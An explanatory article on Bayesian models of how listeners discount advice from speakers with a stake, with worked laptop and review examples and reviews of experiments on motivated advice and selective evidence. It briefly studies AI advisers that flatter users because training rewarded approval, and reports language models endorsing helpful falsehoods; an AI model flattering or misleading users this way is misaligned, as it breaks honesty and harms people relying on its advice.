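# Recursive Bayesian models of communication between AI systems and people with a stake in the outcome

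## Speakers, listeners and interests: the basic model

Recursive Bayesian models of communication describe a listener who decides what to conclude from a message by considering why the speaker sent it, and a speaker who chooses the message by predicting how the listener will interpret it. They are recursive because each party's reasoning models the other's, and Bayesian because the listener updates beliefs using the rules of probability. Psychologists and linguists built many of these models to explain how people understand more than the literal meaning of words, and most of that work assumes the speaker wants to help. The models also apply when the speaker stands to gain from the listener's decision, a situation AI systems now face both as advisers and as readers.

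Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot which laptop to buy, and it recommends one. The company that runs the chatbot earns a commission from the laptop's maker on each sale. How much should the recommendation influence her choice?

The state, s, is what is true, in this case whether the laptop suits the listener's needs. The message, u, is what the speaker says. The action, a, is what the listener does next, either buy or keep looking. The reward, R(a, s), is what she gets from that action in that state. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), the message changes the listener's beliefs about the state, and she then favours the action with the highest average reward under those beliefs.

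Bayes' rule governs the change in belief. For two states it is easiest to read in odds:

P(suits | u) / P(does not | u) = P(suits) / P(does not) × P(u | suits) / P(u | does not)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how informative the message is. In an invented example, the shopper starts at even odds, and a chatbot without a commission would recommend this laptop 80% of the time when it suits her and 20% of the time when it does not. The ratio is 4, so a recommendation raises her probability that the laptop suits her from 50% to 80%. If a commission raises those rates to 95% and 60%, the ratio falls to about 1.6 and her probability reaches only 61%. Although the chatbot is now more likely to recommend a laptop that suits her, its recommendation is weaker evidence because it also recommends unsuitable laptops much more often.

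If a suitable laptop is worth 200 euros to her and an unsuitable one costs her 400, she should buy only if the probability that it is suitable is above 67%. So she buys if the first chatbot recommends it and keeps looking if the second does. A chatbot that recommended the laptop to everybody would have a ratio of 1, and she could ignore its recommendation.

### The cooperative model in three steps

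The shopper cannot look these rates up, so she needs a model of the speaker to supply them. The standard model grew out of the study of ordinary helpful talk. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners read beyond the literal words by assuming that speakers cooperate by saying what is true, saying enough, and not rambling. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) expressed part of that idea mathematically. Its model and later versions are called Rational Speech Act (RSA) models. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out the basic version in three steps.

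It starts from a literal listener, L₀, who takes messages at face value. Write T(u, s) for 1 if the message is true in the state and 0 if it is false. Then

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · T(u, s)

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The literal listener crosses out the states in which the message would be false and leaves the rest as they were.

Next comes a speaker, S₁, who knows the state and chooses among messages by their effect on that literal listener:

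S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · U(u, s)), with U(u, s) = log L₀(s | u) − C(u)

The utility U is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives the true state after hearing the message, minus a penalty C for long or awkward wording. The exponential form, known as the softmax rule, makes the speaker more likely to choose better messages but not certain to choose the best one. The number α, the choice sharpness, sets how reliably the speaker picks the best message. The speaker never sends a false message, because the literal listener would then give the true state zero probability, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

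The last step is a listener, L₁, who runs the speaker backwards:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

This is Bayes' rule again, with the speaker model in the place of the rates that the shopper lacked.

Suppose a product has many reviews, and either all of them or some but not all of them are good. The speaker can say "some are good" or "all are good". The two states are equally likely beforehand, both utterances have zero cost, and α = 1.

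"Some" is literally true in both states, so a literal listener who hears it assigns each state a probability of 1/2. A literal listener who hears "all" is certain of the "all" state. In that state, "all" therefore scores 1 and "some" scores 1/2, and a speaker with α = 1 chooses each message with probability proportional to its score.

| State | Chance of saying "some" | Chance of saying "all" |
|---|---|---|
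| Some but not all are good | 1 | 0 |
| All are good | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The inverting listener compares the entries in the "some" column. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 1/3, or 3, so the probability of "not all" rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The literal listener's ratio for the same word was 1, so the whole increase comes from the message that the speaker could have sent and didn't. A higher α strengthens the inference (at α = 4 the probability reaches 17/18), and prior beliefs can outweigh it. If both listeners started from odds of nine to one that all the reviews were good, "some" would roughly double the odds of "not all" but raise its probability only from 10% to 19%.

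Frank and Goodman tested the idea by showing people sets of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group heard a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third group heard only that the speaker had used an unknown word, so their bets measured the prior. "Blue" should favour the blue square, since a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". With equal priors, the model gives the blue square a probability of 3/5 and the blue circle 2/5. Across the displays, the model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for the speaker group and 0.99 for the listener group.

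Those figures somewhat overstate how well the model fits. Many predictions were 0 or 100, and without them the listeners' correlation was 0.87. The figures are also averages over groups, so they do not show that any one person does these calculations. And a good fit for listeners is little evidence of how real speakers behave. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) says that the model captures what listeners assume, perhaps optimistically, about speakers, and that how rational speakers are is a separate question.

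*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the literal listener has no clear place in Grice's own scheme, and that a speaker who plans for one is naive because she talks as if literal meaning were all there is. This may well be right as a reading of Grice, but Goodman and Frank include the literal listener for a more practical reason. Their model needs a point where the mutual reasoning stops and the dictionary meaning of the words enters, and the literal listener provides it.

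### What "some" means from a seller

These formulas reward the speaker only for giving the listener accurate beliefs, not for an outcome such as a sale. The inference from "some" to "not all" depends on that. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) describes a game-theoretic example by the linguist Michael Franke, in which both players score only if the listener guesses the true state. A speaker who sees that all the objects have some property then has every reason to say "all", so a listener who hears "some" can rule that state out. If the speaker scores for something else, the listener's inference has to be worked out again under the new incentives.

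Suppose a seller says "some of the reviews are good". *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) models an interested speaker by adding a second goal, which is to raise the listener's belief in a conclusion the speaker has picked. Suppose the two goals have equal weight and the seller's conclusion is "all are good". If all the reviews are good, "all" serves both goals better than "some", so the chance that the seller says "some" drops from 1/3 to 1/5. If not all are good, "some" is still the only true thing to say. The listener therefore assigns a probability of 5/6 to "not all", higher than with the neutral speaker, because the seller is more likely than a neutral speaker to have said "all" if it were true.

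That result holds only if the seller tells the truth. If the seller says "all" nine times in ten whatever the reviews are like, both words have a ratio of 1 and the listener stays at 1/2. Economists call messages that are free to send, non-binding and impossible to check "cheap talk", and have a theory of how much information they can convey. The direction of the stake also matters. A rival shop gains if the shopper thinks poorly of the product, so it may say "some" in both states. The shopper then learns nothing from "some", even though it is true.

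When a speaker has a stake in the outcome, what "some" means therefore depends on what the speaker wants and what they are willing to say to get it. Grice's account makes no direct prediction about such speakers, but Pouscoulous and Dulcinati, in *Scalar implicatures in non-cooperative contexts*, take it to imply that hearers should not draw the "not all" inference from an uncooperative speaker, because they cannot expect that speaker to be as informative as the situation requires. The calculation supports this for the rival shop but not for the truthful seller, so a listener needs to know more than whether the speaker is uncooperative.

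A false statement does not prove that a speaker has a stake in the outcome, because a fully benevolent speaker can also have a use for one. Sumers and colleagues simulated a game in which shapes and colours have hidden values and the listener picks one of three objects. The speaker knows the values and may first announce the value of one feature. A speaker who cared only about accurate beliefs always told the truth, and the listener picked the best object 50% of the time. A speaker who cared only about getting the best object picked told the truth 33% of the time and otherwise mostly exaggerated, and the listener picked the best object 77% of the time. But when the listener applied the same beliefs to other sets of objects, the average reward was lower with this speaker (0.49) than with the truthful one (0.54). Both speakers wanted the listener to do well, one in the current choice and the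 other in choices generally, and an adviser with no stake still has to decide which of these to aim for.

### Competence and motive

Advice can also be worth little because the adviser doesn't know. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) says a reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Its example is Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself", even though she knows just as much about them then.

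*Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) used the word "some" to test the competence assumption, that the speaker knows the relevant facts. Fifty people read short stories. In one, Laura has received three letters of a kind that almost always contains checks. She says how many she has opened and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants then divided 100 dollars in bets among the possible numbers of checks. When Laura had opened all three letters, they bet much less on three checks than on two, which is the usual "not all" inference. When she had opened only one or two, that gap disappeared.

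The main tests exclude participants who suspected that Laura knew more than she had seen, so each finding of no gap is based on only about thirty responses. The direct comparison is stronger evidence. People bet reliably less on three checks when Laura had seen everything than when she had not.

The same is true of the reviews case. A speaker who has read only one review and found it good can truthfully say "some" but cannot vouch for "all", whatever the other reviews are like, so her "some" gives no reason to believe "not all". The rival shop's "some" gives no reason to believe it either, and a listener who hears only that word cannot tell whether the speaker lacks information or has an interest in the outcome.

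Interest and ignorance still call for different treatment, because an interest has a direction. The chatbot on commission recommends the laptop 95% of the time when the laptop suits the shopper and 60% when it does not. The chatbot therefore fails to recommend it 5% of the time when it is suitable and 40% when it is not, so a failure to recommend is 8 times as likely if the laptop is unsuitable. Without the commission, those figures would be 20% and 80%, a ratio of 4. A stake weakens advice that serves it and strengthens advice that goes against it, whereas ignorance weakens both.

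Sperber and colleagues think that motive is the larger problem. They argue that other people are mistaken about as often as we are, but their interests rarely coincide exactly with ours, and communication would stop being worthwhile if listeners ignored that. They call the remedy vigilance, which they contrast with blind trust rather than with trust itself. Their paper is more an outline for research than a demonstration, though it cites experiments in which four-year-olds already predict that a dishonest informant will say false things. They grant that adults often rely on a general impression of a person because judging each speaker on each topic takes effort. In the models, L₁ inverts a speaker who wants only to inform, whereas a vigilant listener inverts a speaker who may have a stake in the outcome. One way to model such a speaker is to put a weight, called benevolence, on the listener's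 reward relative to the speaker's own.

### What counts as an interest for an AI system

In these models, a stake is a gain to the speaker that depends on what the listener believes or does. An AI adviser earns no commission itself, but two things can serve as its stake. One is its operator's interest, which reaches the user through the operator's instructions or the products the operator promotes. The other is a tendency learned in training. If training rewarded replies that people liked, the system may lean towards telling people what they like to hear, even without instructions to do so or anyone earning a fee from it.

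Neither case requires the system to want something as a salesman wants his bonus, because the shopper's calculation depends only on how often the message would appear in each state. A learned habit of praising business plans lowers the likelihood ratio of "this is a good plan" just as a commission lowers that of "buy this laptop". A commission is written in a contract, so the operator can disclose it to listeners, whereas a learned tendency may be unknown even to the developer and has to be measured. An AI adviser with neither kind of interest can still be wrong because it lacks competence.

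The models apply whether the AI system is the speaker or the listener. When it advises a person, the person has to be the vigilant listener. The system is the listener when it reads what an interested person says, such as a job application, a refund claim or a seller's account of his own goods. It may either take the text at face value or allow for the writer's motive. The shopper's chatbot may well do both jobs in one conversation. If it reads the makers' descriptions of their laptops before it recommends one, a maker's stake can affect the advice she gets even when no one pays a commission.

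## How a listener should discount advice when the stake is known

A salesman on commission earns the same amount whatever the customer's reasons for buying. The basic speaker, S₁, plans only for what the listener will believe, so a model of the salesman's advice needs a speaker who plans for what she will do. Sumers and colleagues built two such speakers for the cooperative case, in which the speaker wants the listener to do well, and later work added a stake like the salesman's commission.

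### Helpful advice that is false

Both speakers plan for a literal listener, who usually picks the action that looks best if the message is true. Write π₀(a | u) for the probability that she takes action a after message u. The two speakers have these utilities:

Action-oriented: U(u) = log π₀(a* | u), where a* is the best action

Combined: U(u, s) = Σₐ π₀(a | u) · R(a, s)

The action-oriented speaker chooses the best action and tries to make the listener take it. The combined speaker considers the average reward of all the actions the listener might take, weighted by their probability, so it also has reason to steer the listener away from a terrible choice.

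In the earlier game with coloured shapes, a helpful speaker may have reason to say something false. An object's value in that game is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Suppose the listener must choose among a red circle, a blue circle and a green square. Circles are worth 1, blue is worth −1 and the other features are worth nothing, so the red circle is the best choice. If the speaker truthfully says that circles are worth 1, the literal listener values both circles equally and picks the red one 49% of the time (with the listener settings that Sumers and colleagues used). No other true statement makes that choice more likely. If the speaker falsely says that red is worth 1, the listener picks the red circle 91% of the time.

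Across all sets of three objects in the simulation, the listener's average reward was 0.54 with the always truthful speaker, 1.18 with the action-oriented speaker and 1.28 with the combined speaker, which told the truth 36% of the time. Much of this dishonesty comes from planning for one choice at a time. When the combined speaker had to pick a single message for all nine objects in the game, it told the truth 53% of the time, and the listener's average reward across sets of three rose from 0.52 to 0.95. When it always chose its highest-scoring message, it always told the truth, while the action-oriented speaker, which took only the single best object into account, still did so only half the time.

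Simpler experiments could not have revealed these differences, because all three speakers behave identically when one object is the right answer and the others are worthless, as when a listener has to guess which shape a speaker means. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on people with a game that separates truth from usefulness. Participants cared about both, and when the two conflicted they gave up some of one for more of the other. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of task to language models, with a tour guide advising tourists on which mushroom to pick. People were more willing to endorse a false statement the more it would help. GPT-4 Turbo endorsed false statements only when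 instructed to focus on being helpful.

### Adding the adviser's own reward

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, let the speaker's reward differ from the listener's. One of their examples is a trial. The defendant gains from an acquittal whether he is guilty or not, while an eyewitness gains roughly nothing either way. Write R_L(a) for what the listener gets from an action and R_S(a) for what the speaker gets. The speaker's goal is a mixture of the two:

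R_joint(a) = λ · R_L(a) + (1 − λ) · R_S(a)

The weight λ is the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 the speaker considers only the listener's reward, and at λ = 0 only his own. He then chooses a message by the softmax rule, where α is again the choice sharpness:

S₁(u | R_L, R_S, λ) ∝ exp(α · Σₐ R_joint(a) · π₀(a | u))

This is the combined speaker with the joint reward in place of the listener's. He still expects the listener to take his message at face value. The vigilant listener knows that he expects this, and runs the calculation backwards to find out what the recommended action is worth to her:

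L₁(R_L | u) ∝ P(R_L) · S₁(u | R_L, R_S, λ)

Here the listener knows the speaker's reward and his benevolence, so she is uncertain only about R_L. If she were also unsure of the other two, she would have to average over their possible values.

Earlier models in this family mostly assumed full cooperation, and models of deception assumed full opposition. Oktar and colleagues present λ as a scale between those extremes, but a speaker with λ = 0 is indifferent to the listener, not opposed to her. He opposes her only if what is good for him is bad for her. Otherwise his advice is worthless rather than reliably wrong.

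### Two laptops and one commission

Suppose the shopper is choosing between laptops A and B. The better one is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0, and she thinks each is equally likely to be better. The adviser knows which is better and says either "take A" or "take B", expecting her to follow his advice. He earns a commission c, measured in the same units as her reward, if she takes A and nothing if she takes B.

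If A is better, "take A" is worth λ + (1 − λ)c to the adviser and "take B" is worth 0. If B is better, "take A" is worth (1 − λ)c and "take B" is worth λ. When there are only two messages, the softmax rule depends only on the difference between their values, and it becomes the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). So

P("take A" | A better) = σ(α[(1 − λ)c + λ])

P("take A" | B better) = σ(α[(1 − λ)c − λ])

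Since both states are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(A better | "take A") = σ(α[(1 − λ)c + λ]) / {σ(α[(1 − λ)c + λ]) + σ(α[(1 − λ)c − λ])}

With α = 4, λ = 0.5 and c = 1, the square brackets come to 1 if A is better and 0 if it is not, so the adviser recommends A with probability σ(4) = 0.98 in the first case and σ(0) = 0.50 in the second. Once the adviser recommends A, the listener's probability that A is better is 0.98/1.48, or 0.66.

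| Benevolence λ | Commission c | "Take A" if A is better | "Take A" if B is better | P(A better) after "take A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

As with the chatbot on commission, most of the damage comes from wrong recommendations. The commission raises the chance of one from 0.12 to 0.50 for the adviser with λ = 0.5. It hardly changes the behaviour of the adviser with λ = 0.9, so the listener can almost ignore it in his case.

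Benevolence protects the listener only up to a point, though. If B is better, the adviser is equally drawn to both messages when c = λ/(1 − λ), which is a commission of 1 for λ = 0.5 and 9 for λ = 0.9. A friend who gives the listener's interests nine times the weight of his own is therefore no more use to her than the middling adviser if his commission is nine times what the choice is worth to her. The listener needs to know how large the commission is relative to her own stake, not just its size in euros.

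No entry in the last column is below 0.5, so a shopper who knows nothing else may as well follow even the worst of these advisers. The discount affects her choice only when she has other evidence. Suppose that, from her own reading, she puts the odds at three to one for B. If the middling adviser has no commission and says "take A", the likelihood ratio is 7.4 and her probability for A rises to 0.71. If he earns a commission on A, the ratio is 2.0 and her probability for A rises to only 0.40, so she should buy B. If the same adviser says "take B" despite the commission on A, a listener who started at even odds should give B a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.88 if he had no commission.

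In the row for λ = 0.1 and no commission, the adviser has nothing to gain from a wrong answer, yet his recommendation raises the probability only to 0.60. He chooses almost at random because he cares little about the listener and the model gives him no other reason to tell the truth. A real eyewitness who doesn't care about the verdict will usually still say what he saw, out of habit or because lying carries a penalty. The model therefore probably discounts what such people say too much when they have no stake.

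Two listeners who disagree about λ can also draw very different conclusions from the same words. With a commission of 1, a listener who assigns the adviser λ = 0.9 ends at 0.96, while one who assigns λ = 0.1 ends at 0.51. Oktar and colleagues suggest that this contributes to political polarisation, since partisans may assume that sources on the other side are selfish. This is plausible, but their experiments are about consumer and medical advice and do not test it.

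### Explaining away

In the example, laptop A is equally likely to be better whether or not it pays a commission. The commission matters only after the adviser recommends A, because the adviser might have done so either because A is better or because it pays a commission. Learning that one explanation is true gives the shopper less reason to believe the other, an effect called "explaining away".

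Suppose λ = 0.5 and the shopper thinks it equally likely that A pays a commission of 1 or nothing. After hearing "take A", she gives A a 0.75 probability of being better. If she then learns that there is a commission, the probability falls to 0.66, and if she learns that there isn't one, it rises to 0.88. Oktar and colleagues compare this to seeing water on a window. Someone who notices that the sprinkler is on will think rain less likely, even if the sprinkler comes on independently of the weather.

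A listener can have good reason to discount advice without believing that the adviser profits at her expense, though many people believe something like that about salesmen.

It does require that the commission and the quality of the product are unrelated. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, a preprint that develops the same model, the researchers drop this assumption. They add a number ρ between −1 and 1 for how closely the two rewards go together. If the speaker's reward is x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ρ is not negative, the prior probability that the option is good for the listener becomes

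P(R_L = 1 | R_S = x) = (1 − ρ) · 0.5 + ρ · x

For negative ρ, the formula uses |ρ| in place of ρ and 1 − x in place of x. The table below applies these priors to the laptop example with λ = 0.5.

| Relation between the rewards | P(A better) after "take A", no commission | P(A better) after "take A", commission of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Tend to go together (ρ = 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.85 |
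| Tend to conflict (ρ = −0.5) | 0.96 | 0.40 |

When the rewards go together, the commission raises the listener's confidence in A because it is now evidence in favor of the laptop. She could have drawn that conclusion even if the adviser had said nothing. The adviser's words are no stronger as evidence than before, because their likelihood ratio is still 2.0 with the commission and 7.4 without it.

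### Do people discount like this?

Oktar and colleagues first tested the model on 77 adults in the United States. Each participant imagined that someone recommended a credit card called DoubleCash and gave them a sign-up link. The recommender was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger bonuses lowered participants' ratings of the card. The effect was weaker when the recommender was closer to the participant, though this difference was only just statistically significant. When the recommender was a stranger, ratings fell below the neutral midpoint. The two-laptop model can produce such ratings if the rewards conflict, but not if they are unrelated. Participants may have suspected that a card whose issuer pays $1,000 for a referral has a catch.

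The preprint reports two larger experiments, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. The first had 626 participants, each of whom read about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In every version, four informants, chosen to differ in how much they would care about the participant, made a recommendation under each of four levels of incentive. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the recommended option was much better for them than the alternatives. Afterwards they rated how self-interested each informant was and how attractive each incentive would be. The model used each participant's own ratings of the informants, who included strangers and friends, as λ and their ratings of the incentives as R_S. The researchers fitted three other parameters to the data: the sharpness of the speaker's choices,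 the sharpness of the literal listener's choices, and an adjustment to how people used the benevolence scale.

Participants gave more weight to benevolent informants and less to those with large incentives, and incentives mattered less when the informant was benevolent. (The preprint gives the slope for incentives as +0.27 but describes a decrease, so a minus sign is probably missing.) Across the sixteen combinations, average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96 for the credit card, 0.94 for the house and 0.99 for the prescription. Correlations for individual participants were lower (median 0.74, mean 0.60), and 85% were positive.

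The correlations near 1 don't show that people discount advice by the right amount. Stretching or shifting one of the scales doesn't change a correlation, so people whose discount was half or twice the model's could match it equally well. Nobody knows what probability a rating of 5 out of 7 stands for, which also makes the amount hard to check. The experiment does test whether trust rises and falls where the model predicts.

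The second experiment, with 555 participants, linked the informant's reward to the participant's. In the credit card story, the informant and the participant split the referral bonus equally. In the housing story, homes that had to sell urgently came with high commissions and steep discounts, and in the medical story, drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Larger incentives now raised participants' ratings. The model, with two extra fitted parameters for the link between rewards, correlated with average ratings at 0.96 in all three stories. In the credit card story, ratings rose more steeply with the bonus when the informant was closer to the participant, a pattern the model did not capture. The researchers suggest that people may trust a friend more than a stranger to describe the bonus honestly.

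The experiment shows that participants did not mark down every recommendation that came with a payment. The ratings do not quite establish that people trust an adviser more when he shares their interests, because in two of the stories the incentive improved the offer itself. A participant who ignored the informant completely should still have preferred a card that paid her half of 1,000 dollars, or a house with a steep discount. The medical story is better evidence about trust, since a doctor's payment there reflected how well he had treated other people.

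### A simpler rule

A simple rule could reproduce most of the results of the first experiment without modelling a speaker. It sets trust in the recommendation by subtracting the size of the incentive from the informant's benevolence (λ − R_S), and it has no free parameters. It also resembles older research on how people combine information from different sources. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976), in *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility*, asked people to value used cars from the book price and the opinion of a friend whose mechanical knowledge varied. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, added a stake by describing the source as a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral.

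The preprint compares the rule with the Bayesian model using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls as a model's predictions get closer to the data and rises with each free parameter. Lower scores are better.

| Comparison | Bayesian model | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, AIC for all ratings | 32,432 | 31,772 |
| Experiment 1, share of variance explained | 0.317 | 0.319 |
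| Experiment 1, AIC for changes between incentive levels | 12,489 | 12,672 |
| Experiment 2, AIC for all ratings | 30,334 | 30,744 |
| Experiment 2, mean correlation with individuals | 0.41 | −0.16 |

The linear rule fit the first experiment better than the Bayesian model by 659 AIC points. Only 6 of those points come from the AIC's penalty of two points for each of the Bayesian model's three parameters, so simplicity explains little of the lead. The researchers point out that the two explain almost the same share of the variance, and that tiny differences add up over some 10,000 ratings. That is fair, but it makes the first experiment a draw at best for the Bayesian model. The Bayesian model did predict better how much ratings changed from one incentive to the next, which is where benevolence should matter most, but the researchers ran that analysis after the planned ones, so it deserves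 less weight.

*Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on vigilance in language models, cites this line of research as suggesting that an optimal Bayesian model best captures how people judge motivated advice. The first experiment alone does not support a claim that strong.

The second experiment clearly favours the Bayesian model, in a comparison that was part of the registered plan. The linear rule predicts that trust falls as incentives grow, but participants' ratings rose, so the rule's predictions correlated negatively with the average ratings in all three stories. However, the experiment's design made the linear rule very unlikely to fit. The researchers explained to participants why the rewards went together, asked them about it twice, and excluded 83 people who did not understand. Participants who understood the explanation would have known not to subtract the incentive.

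The researchers note that a rule which adds the incentive would do well in the second experiment. But they argue that no single linear rule fits both experiments, because the incentive has to count against the recommendation in one and in favour of it in the other. They concede that people might switch between rules depending on the situation, but say this would serve people well only to the extent that it approximates what the Bayesian model prescribes. On this view, the rules may be how people solve the problem that the model describes.

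This answer works well when the model is used as a standard of good judgment. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a benchmark for AI systems. The model is harder to test as a claim about how people think, because almost any sensible behaviour would be consistent with it. Advice against the adviser's interest might distinguish the rule from the Bayesian model. If A pays a commission and the adviser recommends B, the rule subtracts nothing, because B earns him nothing, and it treats his advice like that of any other adviser with the same benevolence. The Bayesian listener trusts the advice more, 0.97 against 0.88 in the laptop example, because the adviser gave up a commission to give it.

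### Beyond the vignettes

The participants in these studies were Americans on a website for paid research, and in the larger experiments each had an approval rate of at least 98% on earlier tasks. They read short stories in which the bonus was plainly stated, and they rated the same recommendation under four different bonuses, so they could easily tell what the study was about. No one bought anything. This design can show how people reason about a stake once someone has pointed it out, but not whether a customer would think of the commission while a friendly agent shows her round a house.

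Experiments with real advice give some support. In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan had pairs of people answer the same questions one after the other. After a first attempt, the second player saw either the first player's advice or, as if by spying, the first player's actual answer. Competition between the players encouraged dishonest advice and made the second player rely less on the first. According to Wu and colleagues, people moved their estimates on average 0.34 of the distance towards advice and 0.37 towards a spied answer, which is a small difference in the expected direction.

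Other results are less encouraging. In Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, learners had to work out the size and position of a rectangle using clues from informants with different intentions, and had trouble reasoning about clues that were random or deliberately misleading. The experiments in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) concern people who have more or less to gain from paying attention and being accurate. Participants often failed to respond to other people's incentives even when these were transparent, though more accurate participants were more likely to take them into account. These were incentives to be accurate, not to mislead, so the finding does not directly contradict the credit card results, but it suggests that many people do not use information about incentives even when they have it.

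## What true but selected evidence reveals

The adviser in the laptop example could say "take A" even when B was better. Many speakers have less freedom. A seller who shows a customer a test report cannot change what the tester wrote, and the law may punish him for inventing a report. But he can choose which report to show, and a customer who knows what the seller wants can learn from that choice as well as from the report.

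### A speaker who wants to be believed

The speaker modelled by Barnett and colleagues, who wants both to inform and to persuade, fits this case. Write s* for the conclusion he wants the listener to reach, which may or may not be the true state s. The utility of message u is then

U(u; s, s*) = log L₀(s | u) + β · log L₀(s* | u)

The first term is the cooperative speaker's goal, and the second rewards this speaker when the literal listener believes his conclusion. The persuasion weight β sets how much the second term matters. This speaker's utility depends only on what the listener believes, whereas the adviser on commission earned money from what she did.

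He again chooses by the softmax rule, and the vigilant listener again inverts his choice. The rule becomes simpler if he can only choose among true items that are all equally informative about the truth. The first term is then the same for every item and drops out, which leaves

S₁(u | s, s*) ∝ L₀(s* | u)^(αβ)

Only the product of α and β matters here, so α can be set to 1. The listener must consider which other items the speaker might have had but did not show in order to invert this rule.

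### Weak support that counts against the product

Suppose a seller has three independent test reports on a laptop and shows the shopper one of them. Each report gives strong support, gives weak support or is contrary, with these probabilities:

| Report | If the laptop is good | If the laptop is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Contrary | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The shopper starts at even odds. If the seller picks a report at random, a weak one raises her probability that the laptop is good to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.60. If he always shows the best of the three, she sees a weak report only when none of them is strong and at least one is weak. This happens with probability 0.5³ − 0.2³ = 0.117 for a good laptop and 0.8³ − 0.6³ = 0.296 for a bad one. A weak report then lowers her probability to 0.117/(0.117 + 0.296), or 0.28.

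Sellers with a moderate β fall between these two cases. With β = 2, a seller who has one strong report and two contrary ones shows the strong one 80% of the time. The table gives the shopper's probability that the laptop is good after seeing each kind of report, if she knows how the seller chooses which one to show.

| How the seller chooses | After a strong report | After a weak report | After a contrary report |
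|---|---|---|---|
| At random (β = 0) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| β = 2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| β = 5 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Always the best of three | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The weak report has the same text in every row, but it raises the listener's opinion of the product when it comes from a neutral source, leaves it unchanged when it comes from a seller with β = 2, and lowers it when it comes from a more determined seller.

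Selection does not have to hurt a listener who allows for it. If the laptop is bad and the seller always shows the best report, a shopper who allows for the selection gives an average probability of 0.40 that the laptop is good. With a single report drawn at random, her average would be 0.41, so the chosen report serves her slightly better, because she can also infer something from it about the two she did not see. A shopper who takes the best report at face value averages 0.58, so she leans towards a bad laptop even though the report is true.

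To make the correction, she needs to know how many reports the seller had. If he had ten instead of three, being shown a strong one would raise her probability that the laptop is good to only 0.53, since even a bad laptop would have at least one strong report 89% of the time.

### The Stick Contest

Psychologists call this reversal the weak evidence effect. A prosecutor whose only witness gives circumstantial evidence may leave a juror more inclined to acquit than before. The effect alone does not show that people reason about the speaker, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. Other researchers have explained it by biases in how people think up alternative explanations, or by how they combine one piece of evidence with the next. Unlike these explanations, the model predicts that weak evidence should backfire only when the listener expects the speaker to show his strongest evidence.

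The Stick Contest is a game designed to test this. Two contestants see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is above 5 inches, and the other earns one if she decides that it is below. Each contestant may show her one of the sticks but cannot make one up. The judge knows what both contestants want.

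Participants began by predicting which stick each contestant would show first from a set of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. Then they acted as the judge in a new game, saw one stick from one contestant, and marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The weakest evidence was a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer" or a 4-inch stick from the one arguing for "shorter".

The researchers analysed the answers of 723 people, of whom 67% expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. When these participants saw the weakest evidence, their average rating was 34.7, where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant's case. The average among the other 33% was 50.1. One judge reasoned that the contestant arguing for "longer" "would have shown a longer one if it was there". An earlier sample of 708 people gave a similar result, with an average of 37.5 among those who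 expected the strongest stick.

Participants who did not expect the strongest stick were not necessarily naive. In explanations that Barnett and colleagues print, a few said that a contestant would hold back his best stick to look less biased.

### A narrow win for the model

The main rival to the model is a rule that ignores the speaker. It compares the strength of the evidence, e(u), with a reference point r, and moves belief up or down in proportion to the difference:

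new belief = old belief + η · (e(u) − r)

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If r is neutral, supporting evidence can never backfire. If r is a more demanding standard, called the minimum acceptable strength, evidence that falls short of it lowers belief even though it points the right way. A judge following this rule would mark down a 6-inch stick simply because she had hoped for something better.

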